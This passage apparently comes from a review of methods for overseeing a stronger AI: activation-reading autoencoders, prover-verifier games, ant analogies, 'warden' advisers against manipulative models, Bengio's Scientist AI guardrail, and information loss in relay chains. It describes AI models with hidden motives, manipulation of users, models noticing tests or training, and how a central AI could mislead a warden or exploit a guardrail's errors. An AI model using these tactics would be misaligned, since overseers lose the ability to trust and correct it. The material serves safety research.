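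Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers know, so they share the limitation of the vault's reporter. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that doesn't need known answers. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. A "verbaliser" turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs of English, and a "reconstructor" tries to recreate the list from the English alone. The closer the match, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

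The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original list, ĥ is the recreated one, h̄ is the average list and E denotes an average over many cases. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers gave both parts a start by training them on summaries of ordinary text that another Claude model had written. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

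Some of the resulting descriptions led to discoveries that people could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English, and the descriptions suggested that it took the users for native Russian speakers. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in Russian.

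In another case, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

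Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports a test with a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who had the descriptions identified the motive only 12% to 15% of the time, but auditors with other tools did so less than 3% of the time.

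The descriptions also contain many false statements. In the couplet example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm what they suggest by other means.

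Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method itself allows such errors. To recreate a list of activations, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. A false sentence can identify the list just as well as a true one, as long as the verbaliser uses it consistently.

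*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that supports this. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first began with ordinary summaries by Claude, and the second with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first scored 0.70 and the second scored 0.68, although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims did not fit the text. Training on reconstruction also reduced the share of the first autoencoder's claims that fitted the text, from 21% to 7.6%.

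The experimenters used a small, older model and a fifth of the training data Anthropic used for it, and even their ordinary version was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have carried much of the information. For these reasons, the experiment doesn't discredit every description, but it still rules out using the reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true.

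The rhyme experiment offers better evidence, because it tested whether Claude's behaviour changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments can show that an internal state influences a model's behaviour, but not that the description names the state correctly. They apply this to Anthropic's measurements of whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. The state behind those figures could be a belief about being tested or just recognition that the prompt looks artificial.

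### Rewarding the translator for true claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge model rewarded the verbaliser for claims the judge could verify and penalised it for claims the judge could show to be false. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate. But when the researchers used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vague, heavily hedged descriptions that were hard to fault but of little use.

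The judge could verify only claims about the text, because nobody could give it the right answers about what the model was thinking. A verbaliser might therefore learn to be accurate about the text while still making up the model's thoughts. The developers have to hope that honesty about the text carries over to claims about the thoughts, as with the reporter in the vault example.

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests whose answers they could establish independently. In one, Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age, when an author had written a book, or an essay writer's native language. It usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions evidently revealed information that the model had registered but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone. People overseeing a central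 AI don't have this option, because by definition they have no stronger model to consult.

A harder test was whether the descriptions could explain why a model had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. Early in training, the descriptions got better at explaining these errors, but then they stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a translator could describe the central AI's present state accurately and still be unable to explain why it chose one plan over another.

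Longer training made some results worse. For example, descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems improved early on and then declined, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. Developers who chose the version with the highest score could end up with a worse translator.

It helps to make a translator from a copy of the system it reports on. Karvonen and colleagues cite research which found that models explain their own internal workings better than a different model does. A copy also avoids some of the difficulty a weaker AI would have in following a stronger one. But if the central AI has aims of its own, the copy may start with the same aims, and its developers then depend on the extra training to make the copy report those aims.

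### Training a strong model to be easy to check

Another approach trains the stronger system to explain its work more clearly, without using its activations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated the cycle several times, so that each new verifier had to deal with the latest misleading solutions.

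The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although only the small model had taken part in the training. But when the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, people with little time made nearly twice as many errors in assessing its solutions as they had before the training. Training for checkable solutions, however, improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call the "legibility tax".

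A separate translator might avoid some of this loss. One model could solve the problem as well as it can, and another could rewrite the solution for a weaker checker. The rewrite would also need to be checked, since a translator that can't follow a step might replace it with a plausible one.

Clear writing doesn't guarantee honesty either. As the sneaky prover improved, people became worse at judging its solutions. The method works because the experimenters know the correct answers and can tell the prover which role to play. At the power company, nobody could tell from the text whether the central AI was being helpful or sneaky. School mathematics also doesn't test whether people can check solutions that use concepts they lack, since everyone who checks these solutions already has the concepts involved.

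### Ants in charge of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a listener who lacks those concepts. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs from the point of view of these humans. He assumes that each arrangement works as designed, so the humans neither rebel nor lie.

In the fourth memoir, the humans may study the world freely but may help the ants only by giving them information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still die because they can't escape a predator they know about. Then a fungus spreads through the colonies. The humans understand infectious disease but cannot explain it to an ant, and the ants are helpless. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

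The seventh memoir reverses the direction of translation. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has given up asking them and interprets their behaviour and their few messages. After some controversy, it concludes that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator is an engineer who works on the spaceships.

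Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a journey would have to be different from real ants. If the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. An AI that interpreted people's wishes for a central AI would be in the same position whenever it had to decide on options those people could not understand. They could not correct its interpretation, even if it was made in good faith.

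Christiano and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by asking only narrow questions. Their reporter has to say whether the diamond is in the room, which people understand, but doesn't have to explain the trick that removed it. Knowing that the diamond would be gone is enough for people to reject the plan. Similarly, a translator might be able to tell the head of the power company that the hospital will lose power, even if it couldn't explain why.

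Narrow questions let people veto plans, but they don't help people ask for something they have never imagined. In Conitzer's fifth memoir, humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal treatment because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse as a result. Even narrow questions require some correspondence between human concepts and the AI's. Christiano and colleagues worry that an AI's most accurate model of the world may contain nothing that matches "diamond" or "robber".

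The analogy is weakest on learning, because people, unlike ants, can read, study for years and acquire concepts their grandparents lacked. Conitzer considers this objection later in his chapter and finds it plausible that language and culture, with some help from AI, could extend human understanding a long way. But he sees no reason to be confident that this understanding would cover everything important, and notes that after a century people still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively.

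He also limits his conclusion to AI that is roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He thinks it more realistic that people will first face AI that is far superior in speed, scale or engineering but not in every kind of understanding. He thinks many current approaches to safety matter because they may suit such systems. He grants that some of the memoirs may describe acceptable outcomes if people are willing to give up opportunities they cannot understand. He assumes throughout that nobody enhances human brains, and he does not think aligning extremely capable AI is hopeless.

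### Telling the failures apart

A translator may fail because it lacks the answer, because it gives an answer that will please the listener, or because no translation exists. Its report may be equally fluent in each case, so readers need a different test for each cause of failure.

To check a translator's claims, testers can teach the central AI a fact that appears nowhere in its input and measure how often the translator recovers it, as Karvonen and colleagues did with secret words. They could strengthen the test with a control, by also giving the translator activations from a version of the central AI that never learned the fact. If the translator answers just as confidently, its confidence has no basis in the activations. A low recovery rate alone doesn't show whether the translator failed to read the fact or the activations it received didn't contain it.

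A translator that tells the judge what she wants to hear will pass any test in which that answer is also true. Testers therefore need cases in which they know something the judge would get wrong, such as when the operator tampers with her own camera. In these cases, an honest translator will contradict the judge, while a simulator will agree with the judge. Testers can also compare nearly identical cases in which the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. If the translator reports only the obvious tampering, it is probably describing what people can see. But both tests cover only tricks that people, perhaps with AI help, can devise, and a central AI may find others.

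No experiment can prove that a translation is impossible, because a better translator might still succeed. The best available evidence would come from testing whether explanations help the listener make predictions. Suppose engineers receive explanations of the plan and then predict something they can observe later, such as which circuits will overload. If longer and more varied explanations don't improve their predictions but do improve those of a more capable AI, the engineers probably lack the concepts. If the explanations help neither, the translator may be at fault. The engineers can still ask whether the hospital will have power at midnight, because they understand that question and can check the answer themselves.

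## Advisers that warn people about a stronger AI

The head of the power company may not need a translation of everything the central AI knows if another AI warns her when the central AI is misleading her. Suppose the central AI changes the subject or stresses how little time is left whenever she asks about the hospital. A second AI that reads the conversation could point this out without understanding the network model, and leave the decision to her.

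### The warden experiment

*LLM Wardens* tested such an adviser, which it calls a warden, on 120 people recruited online. The study registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each participant made four decisions while talking to an AI. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the other two it was an honest assistant. This mixture made participants less likely to assume that every AI was manipulative. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations and the rest had none.

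The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Decision | The adversary's hidden goal | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Make the participant choose the weaker of two candidates | 19 points (not statistically significant) |
| File access | Obtain access to the participant's whole home folder for a simple website project | 39 points |
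| Board pitch | Make the participant present a bold strategy that may pay less than the safe one | 38 points |
| Investment | Make the participant choose a worse fund that earns the broker a high fee | 45 points |

Each conversation lasted 9 to 11 turns. After each message from the AI, the warden either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note with a risk level, a short explanation and one suggested action. It was instructed to step in if it saw false urgency, appeals to guilt or growing pressure after the participant had resisted, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative. In one file-access conversation, the warden pointed out that a website project did not require access to all of the participant's personal files.

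Overall, the adversary succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The hiring result could be due to chance. On average only about 60 people faced the adversary in each scenario, with and without a warden, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. The warden may also have been less useful in hiring, because choosing between candidates is a matter of judgement. In the investment scenario, participants could calculate which fund had the best expected return, and the warden advised one of them to stick to his calculations.

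Each participant had two adversarial conversations, and in one of them the adversary also received the person's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This made no significant difference in any scenario. The estimates ranged from an 18.8-point drop in success in the hiring scenario to a 20.1-point rise in the board pitch, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

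### What false alarms cost

The warden also interfered with honest assistants. When the assistant was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In hiring, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, it treated honest advice to aim for the highest expected return as possible manipulation, which encouraged some participants to choose safer options.

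Some of this loss did little harm. Participants who refused an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload the particular files it needed. In the board pitch, the warden made participants more likely to choose the better strategy even when the assistant was honest.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the AI it watches is manipulative. Let p be the share of conversations with an adversary, and suppose that a successful manipulation does c times as much harm as a good decision lost to a false alarm. With the averages from the experiment, the warden does more good than harm if

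0.350 × p × c > 0.086 × (1 − p).

If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, more than about 20% of conversations must be adversarial for a warden to do more good than harm. In the experiment, half of them were. If a successful manipulation is 100 times as harmful as the other mistake, about one adversarial conversation in 400 is enough. A warden therefore suits rare, high-stakes decisions better than everyday advice. The calculation assumes that people keep listening after many false alarms, which cannot be tested in an experiment with four conversations per person.

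### Weaker and stronger wardens

The researchers also simulated 16,212 conversations in which language models took the place of the participants. They used models from seven families and added ten scenarios. In one, an AI in an isolated test environment tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. In another, a consultant with a hidden $2 million incentive recommends replacing a team of 15 people with machines.

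In 9,408 of the simulations, all the models came from the same family, with the strongest as the adversary and the weakest as its target. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% of the time with one. Honest assistants lost 14.8 points with a warden, more than in the experiment with people. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a warden with this record does more good than harm only if more than about 40% of conversations are adversarial.

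The warden's capability made surprisingly little difference. The adversary's success rate was 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, 12.8% with one of intermediate capability and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. The gap between the weakest and strongest wardens was statistically significant, but small compared with the effect of having any warden.

Part of the benefit may come from general caution. When the researchers gave targets no warden but told them to look out for manipulation, the warning worked about as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. On a subset of the models, the adversary succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a standard risk notice. Nobody ran this comparison with people, so some of the protection in the human experiment may have come from people simply knowing that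 a warden was present.

A single alert is weak evidence. In the simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about adversaries as about honest assistants. If one assistant in a hundred is an adversary, and adversaries are two or three times as likely as honest assistants to trigger an alert, a single alert raises the probability that an assistant is an adversary to only 2% or 3%. A person should therefore treat an alert as a reason to check something, and a note that specifies what to check is more useful than a risk level.

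The simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and no single model predicted people's decisions well. The simulations are useful for comparing wardens, but they do not show how many people a warden would protect.

### An adversary that knows about the warden

The adversary in these experiments was an ordinary model told to persuade someone in messages of two to four sentences. Its published instructions do not mention the warden, and the researchers did not train it to get past one. A central AI that knew a warden was reading could avoid appeals to guilt and urgency, and mislead the head of the power company by choosing which true facts to tell her. It could also use harmless remarks to trigger false alarms until she stopped paying attention to the warden's notes.

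Participants could also see the relevant facts, which were both candidates' profiles and the odds for each fund. The warden could see them too if they came up in the conversation. At the power company, the evidence that a plan is bad may be in a network model that neither she nor the warden can understand.

The researchers assumed that the warden was loyal. Participants rated it an average of 3.9 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for reliability and competence, although most had little experience with similar systems. That trust would also help a disloyal warden mislead them. It could stay silent about an adversary, or raise alarms about an honest assistant to get people to ignore that assistant's advice. A warden therefore protects people only if it has a reason to report what it sees.

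### Does spotting manipulation take as much skill as manipulating?

One argument in online discussions of AI safety is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker drafts a thousand messages, predicts how each would affect the reader and sends the one it expects to mislead her most. A defender equally good at predicting people would predict the same effect and could warn her, but a weaker defender might see nothing wrong with the message.

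Let X be the judgement that the head of the power company would reach about the plan after careful thought, without interference. Her AI can't observe X. It sees only X′, the opinion she actually holds, and uses it to form its best estimate of X. An attacker sends her a message to shift X′. If her AI knows everything the attacker knows, the message can't push the AI's estimate in a direction the attacker can predict. For example, if both know that the message makes people rate a plan 10 points higher whatever its merits, the AI subtracts the 10 points. A weaker AI that doesn't know about this effect would take her new enthusiasm as evidence that the plan is good.

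A critic in the same discussion asked how this would work in a long conversation about, say, what is morally right. Every message might be something an honest person could say, even though the attacker picked it from many natural alternatives because it favoured a certain conclusion. The defender sees only the messages that were sent. The reply was that the defender would eventually notice that the errors leaned in one direction. But sound arguments also lean towards their conclusion. To tell them from manipulation, the defender has to know whether the arguments are good, which is hard if they rest on knowledge that neither the reader nor her AI has. People would consult a central AI largely because it has such knowledge.

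The critic also worried about over-cautious filters. If everyone's AI flagged unusual messages as possible attacks, people who had honestly changed their minds might keep quiet to avoid suspicion. The filters' standard for what counts as unusual would then influence which ideas spread.

The warden simulations seem to conflict with the claim that a defender needs as much skill as its attacker, but the two would be compatible if the simulated adversaries were manipulating well below the best of their ability. The weakest wardens lowered the adversary's success rate by 21.2 points, and making them as capable as the adversary lowered it by only another 2.7. The argument for the claim concerns an attacker that uses all its skill to predict the reader, whereas the simulated adversaries did not draft and compare a thousand messages. Many of the tactics that the wardens reported, such as guilt, fear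 and peer pressure, are familiar from human writing, where even a weak model can learn to recognise them.

Researchers could test this by training an adversary to get past wardens, as Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover, and comparing wardens of different strengths. If the argument is right, weak wardens should lose most of their value while strong ones keep more of theirs. The researchers would also have to measure false alarms, so that a warden could not do well by objecting to everything.

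### When people already believe the AI

A correct warning is useless to someone who has already made up her mind. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this bias affects people who judge an AI's answers with AI help.

In their first study, 192 participants answered questions that are hard for non-specialists. Each question had two possible answers, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered about 75% of them correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking to it. The researchers had half of them read the model's arguments for both answers first, because earlier research suggested that considering the alternative reduces confirmation bias. They also varied whether participants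 could earn extra money for good answers.

Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, although it did improve accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong. A little arithmetic shows why an overall gain is hard to achieve. Suppose a participant rejects a share a of the model's correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is

0.75 × (1 − a) + 0.25 × b.

Unless b is more than three times a, she does no better than someone who accepts everything. If the model were right 99% of the time, b would have to be more than 99 times a. The more reliable the central AI is, the more selective its critics have to be for doubting it to improve the average result. Doubt can still be worthwhile if the rare errors are much more harmful than the needless rejections.

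In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and looked for evidence online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the guidance, so the guidance may have had the same blind spots. Engineers at the power company might likewise become more confident in a bad plan after researching it.

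Bowman and co-authors reported in 2022 that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. People may talk longer about questions they find harder, so this doesn't prove that the extra conversation misled them. The researchers suggest that some of the benefit may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model does not.

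They cite other discouraging research. A review of 106 experiments found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with the AI usually did worse than the AI alone. In one set of consultancy experiments, where the AI consultant may be defending a wrong answer, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

Participants in the warden experiment had no long record of good advice from the AI to weigh against a warning. Someone who had relied on a central AI for years would be more like the participants who expected GPT-4 to be right. Recchia and colleagues note that a judge is least exposed to confirmation bias if she has no prior opinion and does not know which answer the AI favours. It might therefore help a long-term user if the warden presented the case for and against the hospital outage before she learned what the central AI recommends.

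### A predictor that estimates harm

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build an adviser with no aims of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". It would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that is developing the idea. When LawZero launched in June 2025, it planned to start with open-source models, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

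One proposed use of the predictor is as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. The predictor considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one of them. If that probability is above a limit people have set, the guardrail rejects the action or asks a person to decide.

Suppose the power company has a rule that essential services must keep running. Whether a six-hour outage at a hospital with backup generators breaks the rule depends on what "running" means. A serious risk under any plausible interpretation is enough to stop the plan, so the predictor doesn't have to choose one. It should also allow for errors in its own estimate. If the limit is 1% and the predictor estimates the risk at 0.5% but can't rule out 2%, a cautious guardrail would block the plan.

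*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent may install it, a predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. The paper treats such a predictor as a complement to safety measures for the system as a whole.

### Reasons to expect honesty

Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, including writing by people who lie, flatter and want to survive. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio and his co-authors think both steps can give a model aims nobody intended, and they propose changing what the system learns from and what it is rewarded for.

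The training data for a Scientist AI would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Suppose fifty websites state that a certain transformer can withstand an overload. The data would record that the websites made this claim, and the system would have to explain why. The claim may be true, or the websites may all have copied it from the manufacturer. If someone asks whether the transformer can withstand an overload, the system should weigh these explanations rather than repeat the most common statement.

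The system would learn from a fixed collection of data and score well only by explaining it. Training would never reward an answer for what happens after someone reads it, a property Bengio and colleagues call "consequence invariance". A forecaster whose pay depended on accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, but this system would gain nothing by doing so. It could still predict the effects of its answers without trying to bring them about, just as it could predict a liar's behaviour without lying.

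In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues add several safeguards:

- Every properly posed question has a single correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so there is no choice of answers through which a hidden aim could act.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time.
- Simpler theories start out more probable. If a hidden agenda adds 10 bits to the description of a theory, the theory starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without it.

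Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn part of this reasoning into a mathematical argument. They group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be a limit on how much training can increase such a share by accident. Then

probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

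If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues offer arguments, not measurements, that R and C are small. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger very badly, or many times in a coordinated way, and few predictors would do this by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing particular outcomes.

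### Objections to the predictor as a guardrail

The bound concerns predictors that are themselves dangerous, but an intermediary also has to deal with the AI it watches. A central AI could compare thousands of plans and propose one whose danger the predictor underestimates, and even an honest predictor could then approve it. The 2026 safety argument does not cover questions designed to exploit the predictor's errors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also defines safety relative to what one could reasonably expect from the available data, so if nothing in the data suggests that the transformer is weak, the predictor can meet the standard even though the transformer burns out.

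The proposal also faces the problem of the vault and the diamond, because a predictor asked whether X is true might learn to report what people would believe about X. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and assign each a probability. Training would penalise an explanation that didn't support its conclusion, because it would make these probabilities inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since the system may have knowledge that it cannot express in words.

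*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI that filters prompts for a more powerful AI cannot reliably block all the harmful ones. The obvious remedy is to make this guardrail as intelligent as the system it guards, which the 2025 Scientist AI proposal accepts is necessary. But if people had a trustworthy AI that was equally capable and took about as much computing power to run, it is unclear why they would use the untrusted one.

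One answer is that other people may build powerful agents anyway, and the proposal presents the guardrail partly as protection against them. Also, the predictor only answers questions, so people would need something else to carry out a repair, although Bengio and colleagues suggest that people could eventually build an agent around the predictor. The claim about filters also allows for a guardrail that stops most harmful requests but not all. Such a guardrail would be useful against ordinary misuse, but much less useful against a central AI that could keep searching for an exception.

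Even a predictor with no aims can influence events. If it forecasts a fuel shortage, people may fill their tanks and cause one, even though a forecast of normal supplies might also have come true. Either forecast could prove correct once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which to give. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer, or having a separate program choose between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect. Whoever writes those rules would decide which outcomes the system promotes.

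### Evidence so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the mathematical argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not a guarantee, and says the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions. The paper sets out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but does not provide a finished method for it, so an important part of the design is still missing.

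None of the work listed on LawZero's *Research* page tests a Scientist AI as a guardrail. The only experiment there tests whether existing language models can notice changes to their own activations. The researchers masked some activations or added random noise to them while a model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often perfectly. Developers sometimes use similar masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained. A guardrail model that could tell might behave well in training and differently afterwards.

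Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails for the near future, but warn that these are not perfectly reliable. These models learned by imitating people, so they may have the human-like aims that a Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

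## What is lost or added when models pass messages on

An intermediary with no aims of its own can still get a message wrong. Suppose the engineers at the power company ask whether the hospital will have power at midnight under the central AI's plan. The answer, yes or no, reaches them through several AIs. Each passes it on honestly but reverses it by mistake 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the answer is wrong after n hops is

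½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

where 0.9 is 1 minus twice the error rate. The answer is wrong about 20% of the time after five hops and 33% after ten. The chance that at least one AI makes a mistake is higher, 40% after ten hops, but a second mistake cancels the first. Over a very long chain the error approaches 50%, and the engineers might as well toss a coin.

The general rule behind this is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the central AI's answer, Y the message somewhere along the chain and Z a later message based only on Y. For any such sequence X → Y → Z,

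I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If yes and no are equally likely to begin with, the central AI's answer contains one bit of information. About 0.71 bits remain after one hop, 0.27 after five and 0.09 after ten. Later AIs cannot recover the lost information without another source, however capable they are.

Repetition helps because it adds spare copies before mistakes happen. If three copies travel through separate ten-hop chains and the engineers take the majority answer, they are wrong 25% of the time instead of 33%. Correcting mistakes along the way works better. If every AI sends the answer three times and the next one takes the majority, the error after ten hops is only 7%. But an AI that misunderstands a word will probably misunderstand it all three times, so repetition achieves little. Access to the original is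 more reliable. If an engineer reads the central AI's own answer and misreads it 5% of the time, the error stays at 5% however long the chain is.

The inequality counts information whether or not the reader can use it. A two-page summary contains less information than a plan with thousands of steps, but it may be more useful to the engineers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AIs. A single model with the full text has at least as much information as a team that works from messages about it, but the team may do better if the single model cannot use a long text well.

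### Telephone games with language models

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last player says aloud what they heard. Researchers have played the game with language models to find out how much they change a message and in what direction.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts by human authors through chains of 50 steps, using six models. Some chains had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, while others had to take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not accuracy. They found that texts with different starting points drifted towards common values, which they call attractors. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

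end = a + s × start.

If s is between −1 and 1, sending the texts through chain after chain would move them all towards an attractor, a/(1 − s). For example, if a is 6 and s is 0.5 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, the attractor is 12 years. A text that requires 16 years would require 14 after one chain and 13 after two, while a text that requires 8 would rise to 10 and then 11.

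The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's writing was at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Testing each relay separately may therefore not reveal how a chain of them will behave.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. To measure accuracy, they split each returned text into single claims and had a stronger model check them against the original. Accuracy fell little when the other language was French, but several times faster when it was Thai. When each round passed through both languages and two models shared the work, about 6% of the claims were still accurate after ten rounds.

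The models also added things. One news report described a lorry driver's fine after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the fine was $50,000 and had gone to a bus. By the fiftieth round, the report included an explosion and the bus was receiving compensation.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduced the damage. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy on the French route fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped.

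### What disappears first

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tracked which parts of a message survive repeated relaying. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, such as names, sums and quotations. Gemini 3 Flash then relayed the article 100 times in a chain, each time told to share "the important parts" and with no memory of earlier relays. On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 relays.

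| Content | Share surviving 100 hops | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place, organisation, money, quantities | half or more | over 100 hops |
| People, dates, vote count | a quarter to a half | 7 to 57 hops |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | under a quarter | 1 to 3 hops |
| Claims and expressions of doubt | under a quarter | 1 hop |

The article contained only two expressions of doubt, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But *EAIR* (2026), which tested groups of AI agents on business tasks, found much the same. In 137 of 146 cases, the first summary dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviewed authors and then answered questions on their behalf, presenting stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

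Relaying can also make confident wording more cautious. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners that contained the same facts but were worded with different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, and all were close to 4.4 after 100 hops. If this happened to reports about the power company's plan, "the line will certainly hold" and "the line might hold" would end up sounding much the same, and the head of the company could no longer judge the strength of the evidence from the wording.

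Relaying also reduced differences of opinion. When models passed on a text that presented three views of data privacy, fewer than one view remained on average. When a text contained several arguments about a policy, models more often dropped the ones people find less persuasive, although they kept these about as often as the others when relaying each argument alone. A watcher's unusual but valid objection could disappear from a report in the same way.

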